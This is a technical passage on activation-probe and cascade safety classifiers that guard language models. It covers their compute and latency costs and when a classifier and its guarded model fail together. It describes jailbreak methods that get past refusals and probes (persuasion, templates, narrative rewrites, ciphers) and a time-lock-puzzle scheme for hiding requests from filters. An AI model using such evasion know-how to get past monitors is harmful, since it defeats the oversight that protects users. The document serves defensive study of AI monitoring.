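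The formula also assumes that escalated exchanges have average length. If they were twice as long, the total would rise to 2.9%. The share of exchanges that the probe escalates can also change with the traffic. If many users began asking borderline questions and the probe escalated half of all exchanges, the overhead would reach 12.6%. A provider therefore needs spare capacity for the second stage, or a plan for when it is overloaded.

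Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead of one. The probe clears exchanges that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to the second stage. Because harmful exchanges are rare, skipping the second stage for exchanges above the upper threshold saves little compute unless the probe also scores many harmless exchanges that high.

A provider with a fixed budget could also mix two settings. If one setting escalates 2% of exchanges and another 6%, using each for a random half of the traffic escalates 4% on average. Kramár and colleagues show that such mixing can reach the best available compromise at a given budget, but warn that attackers could exploit it by repeating a request until they randomly get the setting that favours them.

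### Where the 40-fold saving comes from

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that their final system needs about 40 times less compute than an earlier design. Only part of that saving comes from reusing hidden states. The table compares four systems, with the last-generation system set to 100.

| System | Relative compute overhead | Share reaching the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation, with separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | not applicable |
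| Single exchange classifier | 150 | not applicable |
| Small separate classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | about 10% |
| Probe, then a separate classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% |

An exchange classifier processes the response together with the prompt. The single exchange classifier in the table is a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses 50% more compute than the last-generation system, partly because that system checked responses with a smaller model. The 40-fold figure compares 150 with 3.5, on a scale where the last-generation system is 100. The saving relative to that system is about 29-fold.

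The drop from 150 to 27.8 is a factor of 5.4, none of which came from an attached head. The team moved to newer models, improved the software that runs them, and put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The updated second stage alone gave a threefold reduction, and the cascade gave the remaining factor of 1.8.

The drop from 27.8 to 3.5 is a factor of 7.9, and this is where the probe comes in. The cascade formula reproduces it. The smaller classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one, so with 10% escalated the two-stage system costs

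$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10\right) C_2 = 0.433\,C_2$$

The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of this compute, which matches the share the team reports. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalating 5.5% of exchanges leaves $0.055\,C_2$, a 7.9-fold reduction. If the escalated share had stayed at 10%, the reduction would have been 4.3-fold. The rest of the 7.9-fold reduction comes from escalating fewer exchanges, which depends on both the threshold and the quality of the probe.

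The paper also reports a larger saving on a fixed set of exchanges about CBRN weapons, where a cascade with a probe used 100 times less compute than running the separate classifier on every exchange. Since the separate classifier uses nearly all of the compute, this implies that the probe escalated about 1% of the exchanges. At the 5.5% escalation rate from production traffic, the saving would be about 18-fold. The production figure is a better guide for a provider because it comes from a month of real requests.

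Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to compute if it guarded Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The published ratios give a similar figure of 0.8%, which is 3.5% of the first system's 23.7% overhead, though the comparison is rough because the two overhead percentages are for different guarded models. The same guards would add a larger percentage to a model that uses less compute, and Anthropic gives no overhead for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the production system guards.

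### Google DeepMind's ratios

Kramár and colleagues found that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as language models prompted to judge the same requests. Their main probe designs cost almost the same, so a provider can choose among them by detection quality alone. The team also notes that checking every request with a model as capable as the guarded one could double serving costs.

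Google's cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. If the probe's cost is negligible, the cascade sent about 2% of requests to Flash. For the setting with the fewest errors, the main comparison puts this share at 8%, but an appendix puts it at about 3%. The cascade would then cost about one twelfth or one thirty-third as much as Flash, respectively. Either saving is large, but these shares come from test sets and may differ in production.

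### Delay for the user

Reducing arithmetic doesn't always shorten the wait. A small separate classifier can run on another processor while the guarded model processes the prompt, so it need not delay the first token of the response. Among the single classifiers that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared, only the suffix probe and the retrained layer might increase the delay, because they append a question. The server could start the response while it waits for the result, but the user might then receive some text before the check finishes.

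For responses, the attached head has the advantage because it can score a token while the guarded model is still computing the next one. A separate classifier is always at least one forward pass behind, so the provider has to either hold back each token until the classifier has finished or let the user receive unchecked tokens.

The Ant Group team measured how much delay SingProbe adds to Ling-3.0-flash, a model with 124 billion weights. Each request had 8,192 prompt tokens and 1,024 response tokens, and the server handled between one and 32 requests at once. The team ran eight rounds at each load and compared the median times with and without SingProbe. The table gives the average increase and its standard deviation across rounds.

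| Requests at once | Time between tokens, head runs only in decoding | Time to first token, head also runs in prefill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18% ± 0.15 | +0.89% ± 0.29 |
| 4 | +0.30% ± 0.12 | +1.85% ± 7.77 |
| 8 | +0.26% ± 0.09 | +1.01% ± 0.53 |
| 32 | +0.45% ± 0.18 | +1.34% ± 0.37 |

The team's claim of less than 0.5% serving overhead refers to the time between tokens. Scoring the prompt as well increased the time to the first token by roughly 1–2%, though some of these measurements were very noisy. The increase in time between tokens was more than twice as large with 32 simultaneous requests as with one, although the team concludes that the overhead doesn't grow with the load. A busy production server may handle many more than 32 at once, so a provider should repeat the test at its own load.

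These delays are small, but much larger than one would expect from the head's size. SingProbe has about 0.004% as many weights as the guarded model (5.18 million), but it increased the time between tokens by at least 40 times that percentage. The number of weights is only a rough measure of how much arithmetic a model does, but fixed overhead, such as starting extra operations on the processor, probably accounts for much of the gap.

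Another Ant Group experiment measured how much time a second full-size branch adds. *SingProbe-Med*, a version for medical advice, uses attached heads to decide when to steer the answers of a model with 100 billion weights. Steering requires a second copy of the computation with adapted weights. Requests took 37.3 seconds on average without steering and 60.9 seconds when both branches ran throughout. The team estimated that the heads alone would add 0.06 seconds, and that running the second branch for only 64 tokens would add 1.8 seconds. The second branch changes the answer rather than classifying it, but as in a cascade, running the larger computation only when the heads trigger it saves time.

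A cascade adds no delay for most users, but a few wait noticeably longer. If the second stage takes 200 milliseconds and the probe escalates 5.5% of exchanges once each, the average added delay is 11 milliseconds, but each affected user waits the full 200. The wait is longer if the probe escalates late in a response, because a separate classifier that has been idle has no cache for the conversation and must first process the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

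### Loading weights and storing state

Memory speed usually limits decoding, so the time needed to load a classifier's weights matters more than its arithmetic. If the processor reads 3 TB per second and each weight takes two bytes, loading the 54 GB of weights in a 27-billion-parameter model takes 18 milliseconds per step. A 4-billion-parameter guard would add 2.7 milliseconds on the same processor. The all-layer probe for Gemma has about 333,000 weights, which take 0.2 microseconds to load.

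Starting an operation on such a processor can take several microseconds, however, so the number of operations matters more to the probe's speed than their size. If the server started one extra operation of 5 microseconds at each of 62 layers, it would add 0.3 milliseconds, or 1.7% of the step. Engineers can avoid most of this by merging the probe's work with operations that the server already performs. A linear probe makes this easier because its score is a sum over layers:

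$$z_t = b + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell^\top h_t^{(\ell)}$$

The server can add each layer's contribution to a running total and discard the hidden state as usual, so it doesn't have to keep all 62 hidden states until the end of the step.

Heads that combine tokens also need to remember something about earlier ones. An attention probe might seem to need the hidden state of every earlier token, because each new token changes all the attention weights. Kramár and colleagues show that two numbers per query-value pair are enough. Let $A_n$ be the weighted average of the first $n$ token scores and $Z_n$ the sum of their unnormalised weights. When a token with weight $a_{n+1}$ and score $v_{n+1}$ arrives, the server computes

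$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + a_{n+1}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{a_{n+1}}{Z_{n+1}}\,(v_{n+1} - A_n)$$

In the earlier example, 999 ordinary tokens each have a score of −4 and a weight of 1. A token with a score of +3 and a weight of 148 has a share of 148/1,147, or 13%, so the average rises to about −3.1. Recomputing the attention over all 1,000 tokens gives the same result. In practice the server stores the logarithm of $Z_n$, because the weights are exponentials and their sum can become too large for the processor to represent.

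The method works because the probe's query is the same for every token. SingProbe computes a new query from the hidden states at each token, so it presumably has to store the keys and values of earlier tokens, as the guarded model does. Its memory use would then grow with the length of the text.

### Prefix caching and batching

Prefix caching can leave most other attached heads without their input, as it does a retrained branch. Suppose a conversation has 10,000 tokens in the cache and the user adds 50. The server computes new hidden states for only those 50 tokens. A head that scores the whole conversation would lack hidden states for the first 10,000, and recomputing them would multiply the prefill work by about 200.

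The solution is to save the head's running state alongside the cached keys and values. This state stays valid for any request that starts with the same text, and its size depends on the head.

| Head | What the server saves for the cached text |
|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | Sum of the scores and number of tokens |
| Maximum of a moving average | Current average and highest average so far |
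| Attention probe | Two numbers per query-value pair |
| Maximum of ten-token plain means | Last nine scores and highest mean so far |
| Suffix probe | Nothing beyond the ordinary cache |
| One retrained layer, invented model | 2,048 numbers per token |

Servers usually store the cache in blocks of tokens and may reuse only some of the blocks, so they must save a copy of the head's state at the end of each block. For most probes this takes very little memory. But if the provider changes the head, it must discard the saved states, even though the guarded model's cache is still valid.

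A server that batches requests processes tokens from many of them in one step, so it loads the model's weights once for all of them. The head can also score the whole batch in one operation, but it must keep a separate running state for each request. Requests join and leave the batch as responses begin and end, and mixing up their states would let one user's text affect another user's score. When the head flags a response, the server must stop it without delaying the others.

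Separate classifiers such as HaloGuard 2.0 also benefit from batching, but only if there is enough traffic to fill a second model's batches. An attached head doesn't have this requirement, which is an advantage for a provider with few users.

The Ant Group team has built SingProbe into SGLang and vLLM, two widely used serving programs, so that the same system handles decoding and scoring. Providers therefore don't need to send text to another service and coordinate the replies. However, an attached head needs access to hidden states inside the main server, while a separate classifier can run without changes to that server.

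### Heads and speculative decoding

Many servers speed up decoding with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens at once. The guarded model checks them all in a single forward pass and keeps only those it accepts. The head therefore receives several hidden states per step, including some for rejected tokens that never reach the user.

Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens and the guarded model accepts the first two. A head that keeps a moving average must use only the scores of those two. If it has already updated the average with all four, the server has to restore the average to its value after the second token. A stored maximum must be restored too, because a high score from a rejected token would otherwise remain until the end and could cause the response to be stopped.

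Scoring a group of tokens together also spreads the head's fixed overhead over more tokens and lets the server check the accepted ones before sending any of them. A server could even use the head to reject drafts that look harmful, but the head would then change the text the model writes instead of only classifying it.

### Training cost

Running the guarded model once over the examples is the most compute-intensive part of training a probe on one layer. Kramár and colleagues saved the hidden states from this run, so they could train their probes on small machines that could not have run Gemini. Each probe went through its training data 1,000 times, so without the saved states, they would have had to run Gemini on each example 1,000 times instead of once.

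Storing hidden states for training is harder when probes use many layers. In the invented model, the short training set that takes 13 GB for one layer would take 416 GB for all 32. Kramár and colleagues report that the Anthropic team recommends generating hidden states during training instead, and they attribute this recommendation to Anthropic's use of many layers. The Gemini experiments showed that long prompts cause a similar problem even with one layer.

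Retraining the last layer takes more computation than fitting a linear probe, but less than fine-tuning the whole model. Training a layer takes about three times the arithmetic of running it, because the training signal also has to pass backwards through it. For a model with 32 equal layers, fine-tuning everything therefore takes about as much arithmetic per token as running 96 layers. Retraining only the last layer takes about as much as running 34 (31 for the fixed layers and three for the trained one), which is almost two thirds less. If the provider saves the output of layer 31, later training runs need only the computation for the last layer.

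A separate classifier built from a smaller model can still take less compute to train than a branch on a very large model, since the branch's training data must pass through the large model at least once. The provider can also use the same separate classifier for several guarded models, while each of those models needs its own attached head.

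## When the classifier and the generator fail together

A classifier head that reuses the guarded model's hidden states shares a weakness with the model. A prompt that changes those states enough to make the model comply might also make the head score the request as harmless. A single attack would then get past both the model's own refusal and the classifier.

### The argument for shared failure

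The argument has three premises. First, an attached head receives only hidden states, not the text. Second, a jailbreak has to change the hidden states, because the model's response depends on the prompt only through them. Third, the change that stops the model from refusing may also remove the signal the head uses. The design of transformers and attached heads guarantees the first two premises, but researchers have to test the third.

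Suppose attackers send 1,000 harmful prompts, of which the model answers 100 and the classifier misses 100. About 10 attacks get past both if the two fail independently, but all 100 do if the classifier misses exactly the prompts that the model answers. The classifier's overall miss rate is 10% in both cases, so a provider also needs to know its miss rate among the prompts that the model answers.

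### Harmfulness and refusal in the hidden states

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether a model that fails to refuse a harmful request also fails to represent the request as harmful. They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In these models' prompts, a few formatting tokens after the user's request mark the end of the user's turn. They compared the hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

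At each position and layer, they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. This gave two centres, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$. They then scored other requests by

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. With centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a hidden state of (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which puts it on the harmful side.

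When the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, its activations at the last token of the request still mostly fell on the correct side of the boundary between harmful and harmless. At the last token of the prompt, they mostly fell on the wrong side, because the side depended on whether the model refused. A probe on that token may therefore learn to predict refusal, in which case it would fail whenever the model does.

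The team also tested cause and effect by changing the hidden states directly. After each harmless request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction (the difference between the harmful and harmless centres) to the hidden states changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the corresponding direction for refusal generally left them at "No". Part of this contrast may come from where the team added each direction. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token because it had little effect when added to the request alone.

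Jailbreaks that used role-play templates or suffixes of optimised nonsense text generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness score stayed high in some cases. Persuasion, which rewords a request with arguments for answering it, sometimes made the harmfulness score negative as well.

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a classifier called Latent Guard, which averages the score over all layers and flags a request if the average is above zero. They computed the centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that Latent Guard and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 each caught. It includes only prompts that the guarded model did not refuse, because the classifier and the model can fail together only on those.

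| Prompts the model answered | Llama 2, Latent Guard | Llama 2, Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3, Latent Guard | Llama 3, Llama Guard 3 | Qwen2, Latent Guard | Qwen2, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 91.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 6.8% | 75.0% | 17.8% |
| Templates | 100.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 91.4% |
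| Plain harmful requests | 93.9% | 45.5% | 59.3% | 37.3% | 54.6% | 59.4% |

A prompt can get past the model without hiding its harm from the classifier head. In every case but one, Latent Guard caught more than half of the persuasion prompts that the models answered. But the model and the classifier do sometimes fail together, and Latent Guard missed between 25% and 58% of those prompts.

Llama Guard 3, the separate classifier, missed at least 82% of the same persuasion prompts, so the result doesn't favour it. Some of those prompts may also be less harmful than labelled, because persuasion often turns a direct request into a hypothetical exercise. And the team counted any response without a common refusal phrase as an answer, even if it was useless to an attacker.

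Latent Guard did worse on data unlike its examples. On ToxicChat, the versions for Llama 3 and Qwen2 caught 32% and 34% of the harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 47%. Both versions also flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts as Llama Guard 3 did. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof, and they don't know whether larger models separate harmfulness from refusal in the same way.

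### Why a head might catch what a separate classifier misses

The opposing argument is that a harmful response is useful to an attacker only if it is correct, and the model can't produce correct instructions without representing what they are about. If a user writes a request in a cipher, for example, the model has to decode it to answer, so its hidden states must at some point contain the decoded meaning. A small separate classifier may be unable to decode the same text. If the model can't decode it either, it can't give a useful answer, so there is little to catch.

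There is some evidence of this for ciphers. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Youstra and colleagues as showing that probes defend better than language models against cipher attacks specifically. Anthropic's retrained layer also did well on test prompts that included unfamiliar disguises.

But a model can represent a subject without representing it as harmful. It could represent a synthesis route as ordinary chemistry, and the head would then need training examples that link this chemistry to weapons. A model might also decode only part of a request during prefill and work out the rest while writing, so the argument supports heads that score the response more than heads that score only the prompt. It does not apply when an attacker splits a task across several conversations, because no single set of hidden states contains the whole task.

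### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a separate classifier can fail because it has less computing time than the model. Their main theorem is that, for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, some language model can be made to produce harmful output by prompts from a second source, and no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

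A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a fixed amount of computation that they can't speed up by using more processors. The version in the proof takes a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time:

$$f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Here $n$ is the product of two secret primes. For example, take $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. The solver has to compute 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The puzzle's maker knows the primes, so they can compute $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, find that $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and get $2^4 = 16$ directly. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings, so solving one takes much longer than making it.

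In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key, and hides the result in an innocent-looking prompt. A program that writes prompts normally uses random bits to choose each token. If a token should have a probability of one quarter, for example, the program can draw two bits and choose the token when both are 0. The attacker replaces the random bits with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look just as random. The resulting prompts have practically the same distribution as innocent ones. The model in the proof works backwards from the tokens to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect that there is a hidden request.

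The result assumes that the filter is significantly faster than the model, which is the usual reason for using a small guard. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals when deployed, though it may query the model during training. The theorem concerns a model that the authors designed to solve these puzzles. They accept that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

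Other theorems in the paper cover stronger filters. Under a weaker cryptographic assumption, for example, no polynomial-time filter can detect the hidden requests if the model and the attacker share a secret key. A theorem about responses covers filters that run even longer than the model, but it defines harm by a message hidden in the response that no efficient filter can recover. That is far from the usual case of weapon instructions, which a person must be able to read and follow.

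Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. Their theorem doesn't apply to an attached head, which has access to the model's internals, but that doesn't mean a head would succeed. A transformer runs a fixed number of layers during prefill, so it would have to spread the long series of squarings needed to recover the request over many decoding steps. A head that scored only the prompt would finish before the model had recovered the request. A head that scored the response would have access to the relevant hidden states but would still have to recognise them.

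### Three causes of a miss

When a head misses a harmful prompt, the cause may be the model, the head, or where the head takes its input, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Test | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not represent the harm | The model fails to recognise it when asked, and new heads at many layers and tokens also fail | A more capable classifier, or more information about the user |
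| The head does not use the information it receives | A new head on the same hidden states catches the prompt | Better training data, or another rule for combining token scores |
| The information appears at a later token or in another layer | A head that reads that token or layer catches the prompt | Scoring the response, or reading several layers |

Showing that the model doesn't represent the harm is hard, because a better head might still find the signal. The negative harmfulness scores on persuasion prompts are consistent with a missing representation, but Latent Guard uses a single pair of centres, which might not capture the form in which the model represents the harm.

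Zhao and colleagues provide clearer evidence of heads that don't use the available information. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Latent Guard for Qwen2 caught only 21.5% of the harmful sexual content. It caught 94.1% after the team added a small number of similar examples (for instance, 50) to the harmful centre. The hidden states were the same in both tests, so they must have contained a usable signal. The team reports only the share of harmful content caught for this dataset, so the change may also have raised the false-positive rate.

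Such gaps arise partly because models represent harmfulness differently for different kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, whereas the equivalent figure for refusal was 0.89. The team also subtracted harmfulness directions from the hidden states of hateful and violent requests to test whether the model would then say that the requests could not cause harm. It said this for all the requests when the direction came from their own category, but for only 32% when it came from political campaigning. A classifier head trained on one kind of harm may therefore miss another that the model represents clearly.

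*PGuard* reports that the clearest safety signals can appear at different depths for different prompts, and even for different tokens in one prompt. A head on one fixed layer could therefore miss a signal that is clear a few layers later. In the TrajGuard tests, the signal often appeared only after the model had started writing.

### Disguised attacks on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested the Gemini probes described earlier on two kinds of disguised attack, neither of which appeared in the training data. For the first, they applied publicly known jailbreak templates to their short cyberattack prompts. For the second, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite each short attack as a narrative that naturally included the request. A rewrite can accidentally make a harmful request harmless, so they used an automated grader to check that the model's response was harmful.

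The selected probe in the table is the rolling attention probe. The second row shows the same training design with the highest single-token scores instead of ten-token averages.

| Classifier | Plain attacks missed | Templates missed | Narrative rewrites missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 6.71% |
| Same design, single-token maxima | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 12.75% |
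| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 11.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 6.71% |

On plain attacks, the selected probe and prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same miss rate. Templates left Flash's miss rate almost unchanged and lowered the probe's. Narrative rewrites raised both miss rates, but the probe's rose to twice Flash's.

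The template results count against a simple version of the shared-failure argument, since this disguise made the attacks easier for the probe to detect. The template text itself may raise the score, which testing harmless requests in the same templates would show. The mean probe used the same layer but missed 70% of the template attacks, so most of those misses came from its head and threshold rather than from missing information in the model.

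The percentages correspond to 183 misses by the probe and 89 by Flash among 431 rewrites, so Flash must have recognised as harmful at least 94 of the prompts that the probe missed. Flash is also the guarded model, so those misses can't be explained by the guarded model completely failing to understand the prompts.

But this doesn't prove that the probe's layer contained the answer. The prompted version of Flash receives instructions to look for attacks before it processes the text, which changes its hidden states. The probe has to use the hidden states produced when Flash processes the same prompt as an ordinary request, and these may never encode that the story contains an attack.

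The second row of the table suggests that part of the gap comes from how the probe combines scores. Using single-token maxima nearly halved the misses on rewrites but also nearly doubled the share of harmless security questions the probe flagged. Flash flagged even more of these questions, so its lower miss rate partly reflects a greater tendency to flag anything about security. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the same share as the selected probe and missed 33.87% of the rewrites. At that equal false-alarm rate, the prompted model's lead shrinks from 22 points to 9, though Pro is not the model the probe reads.

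The main results show that narrative rewrites are hard for these probes. But they don't separate the prompts that the production version of Gemini would have refused from those it would have answered, so we can't tell how often the probe and the model fail on the same prompt. The results also cover only probes that read the prompt. A head that reads the response might have caught some of the rewrites once Gemini began to write the attack.

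Attackers can also optimise inputs against a particular head. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Probes that learn wording instead of harm

A probe can score well on its test set without detecting harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, mainly using the last layer's hidden state at the last token. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. On two other collections of harmful prompts, they caught between 0% and 31% of HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of AdvBench.

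Using larger models didn't solve the problem. In one comparison, the probe on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 caught 15.2% of AdvBench, while the probe on the 70-billion-parameter version caught 0.4%.

The team then looked for simpler explanations of the high scores on familiar data by training a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short word sequences without using a language model. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. A classifier can therefore succeed on these datasets by recognising typical wording.

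In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless but kept the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of the altered prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the form of the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. The probes also flagged 40–80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

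These results are strong evidence that the probes used sentence form and trigger words, but weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain. Each probe learned from one harmful and one harmless dataset, so it could use any difference between the two. If most of the harmful examples are questions and most of the harmless ones are instructions, a probe can classify nearly all of them correctly by separating questions from instructions. This may explain the worst results, where probes trained on the ForbiddenQuestions dataset missed most of AdvBench, which contains many direct commands.

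Better training data can prevent part of this problem. The Gemini training data included harmless security questions that sound like attacks, and the selected probe flagged only 6.71% of such questions in the test. The two studies used different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a provider should test a head on harmless prompts with alarming wording and on harmful prompts with no alarming wording before trusting a high accuracy score.

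The model and the head can also fail together if both depend on wording. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the models refused some harmless requests that contained alarming words, even though the hidden states for those requests were on the harmless side. This suggests that refusal depends partly on wording. A harmful request rewritten without the usual wording could then get past both the model's refusal training and a head that had learned the same cues, even if the hidden states still encoded the harm. The narrative rewrites used in the Gemini attacks may have worked partly in this way, although the study of those attacks didn't test this.

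### The blind-spot study

In a note dated November 2026, Mitra wrote that errors in his evaluation code leave the results of his June 2026 paper, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, unsupported. The paper had reported that defences based on the prompt's hidden states consistently missed one type of attack, and that a probe on the first tokens of the response caught it. It therefore provides no evidence that this more general weakness exists or that the probe fixes it.

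Mitra maintains a theoretical claim from the same paper about defences that compare the hidden state at a single layer with a region typical of harmless text and intervene only when the state lies outside it. He argues that such a defence can't stop an attack whose hidden states fall inside the region, even if the defence repeats the check at every token.

Almost by definition, a classifier that reads the guarded model's hidden states misses harmful prompts whose hidden states it scores as harmless. Mitra's experiments were supposed to measure how often a harmful prompt can produce such hidden states while the model still gives a useful answer, and his proof sketch also relies on a statement based on those measurements. Without them, we know how this kind of defence could fail but not how likely it is to fail.

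### Altered weights and serving faults

The model and the head can also fail together for reasons unrelated to how the model represents harm. They share weights and usually run in the same server process, so one change or fault can affect both.

Fine-tuning is one such change, because it can both weaken refusals and alter the head's input. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The model began to answer other harmful requests, but those requests' harmfulness scores hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still have flagged them. The experiment covers only this narrow kind of fine-tuning. An attacker who can replace the weights on the provider's server may also be able to switch off the head.

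Formatting errors can have a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues left out the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, the models refused 59–85% of harmful AdvBench requests, down from 96–100%. A bug that dropped these tokens in production would therefore weaken refusals and change the input to any classifier head that reads the prompt's last token.

The server can also give the head the wrong numbers without changing the model's responses, because the mistake affects only the copy of the hidden state that goes to the head. *PGuard* explains that some models keep the hidden state in two parts during serving, and that the server has to add them to recover the vector the head was trained on. Suppose one part contributes −2 to a linear probe's logit and the other contributes +5. The correct logit is +3, which would flag the text at a threshold of 0. If the server passes on only the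 first part, the logit is −2 and the head doesn't flag the text.

A fault that stops the classifier head from working can go unnoticed for a long time. Harmful requests are rare, so a broken head produces almost the same record as a working one that has had nothing to flag. A provider can detect the fault by regularly sending known harmful and harmless test prompts through the production server and checking that the scores match those from training.

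## What a separate classifier adds to an attached head

A separate classifier may catch attacks that an attached head misses. How many of these it catches depends on how often both miss the same attack, which their individual miss rates don't show.

### Independent and overlapping errors

Two classifiers make independent errors on harmful exchanges if a miss by one doesn't change the probability that the other misses. The probability that both miss is then the product of their miss rates. Suppose an attached head and a separate classifier each miss 20% of 1,000 attacks. The table shows how the attacks divide if the errors are independent and if they mostly overlap.

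| | Independent errors: classifier catches | Independent errors: classifier misses | Overlapping errors: classifier catches | Overlapping errors: classifier misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head catches | 640 | 160 | 780 | 20 |
| Head misses | 160 | 40 | 20 | 180 |

The attached head alone would catch 800 attacks. A system that blocks everything either classifier flags would catch 960 if their errors are independent and 820 if their errors overlap.

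Blocking when either classifier flags an exchange also increases false positives. If each classifier flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and those errors are independent too, the pair flags almost 0.2%. To compare the pair fairly with a single classifier, the provider has to raise the thresholds until the pair flags no more harmless exchanges than the single classifier did.

An ensemble averages the two logits and applies a single threshold. If each logit varies around its typical value with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two variations have correlation $\rho$, the average has standard deviation

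$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Suppose the logits for harmful and harmless exchanges each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful ones average 4 points higher. With a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, one classifier misses 18% of the harmful ones. Averaging the logits of two equally good classifiers reduces this to 13% if their logits have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, and to 0.5% if the correlation is zero. A second classifier therefore helps much more if it errs on different exchanges, even if it is no more accurate than the first.

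### How far the errors of a probe and a classifier overlap

In their offline test on red-teaming exchanges, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also measured how similarly the probe, the fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller separate classifier ordered the same exchanges. They used Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ exchanges without ties it is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an exchange's two ranks. If one classifier ranks four exchanges 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, the correlation is $1 - 24/60 = 0.6$.

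The probe correlated less with the Haiku classifier than the two separate classifiers did with each other. The team concludes that the probe uses signals that complement theirs, although all three learned from the same kind of data.

A low rank correlation between the two classifiers' scores is, by itself, weak evidence that the separate classifier adds anything to the attached head. The correlation is measured over all exchanges, but a provider needs to know about the attacks that both classifiers miss. A noisy classifier would also correlate poorly with every other classifier without being useful.

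The ensemble results are better evidence, because averaging in pure noise would not improve detection. The team combined each pair of classifiers as $\alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha)z_2$ and set every ensemble's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, and equal weights worked nearly as well as the best weights. Combining the two separate classifiers helped only modestly and used more compute.

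The team chose each $\alpha$ to minimise successful attacks on the test set, which makes the ensembles look better than they would on new data. The bias is probably small, because each ensemble has only one adjustable weight and equal weights did nearly as well.

It is less clear why the probe complements the Haiku classifier. The benefit might come from reading hidden states, or it might come from using a different model, since the probe reads the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4 and the two separate classifiers are built on other models. A separate classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 might also make different errors from the Haiku classifier. The comparison doesn't include one, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

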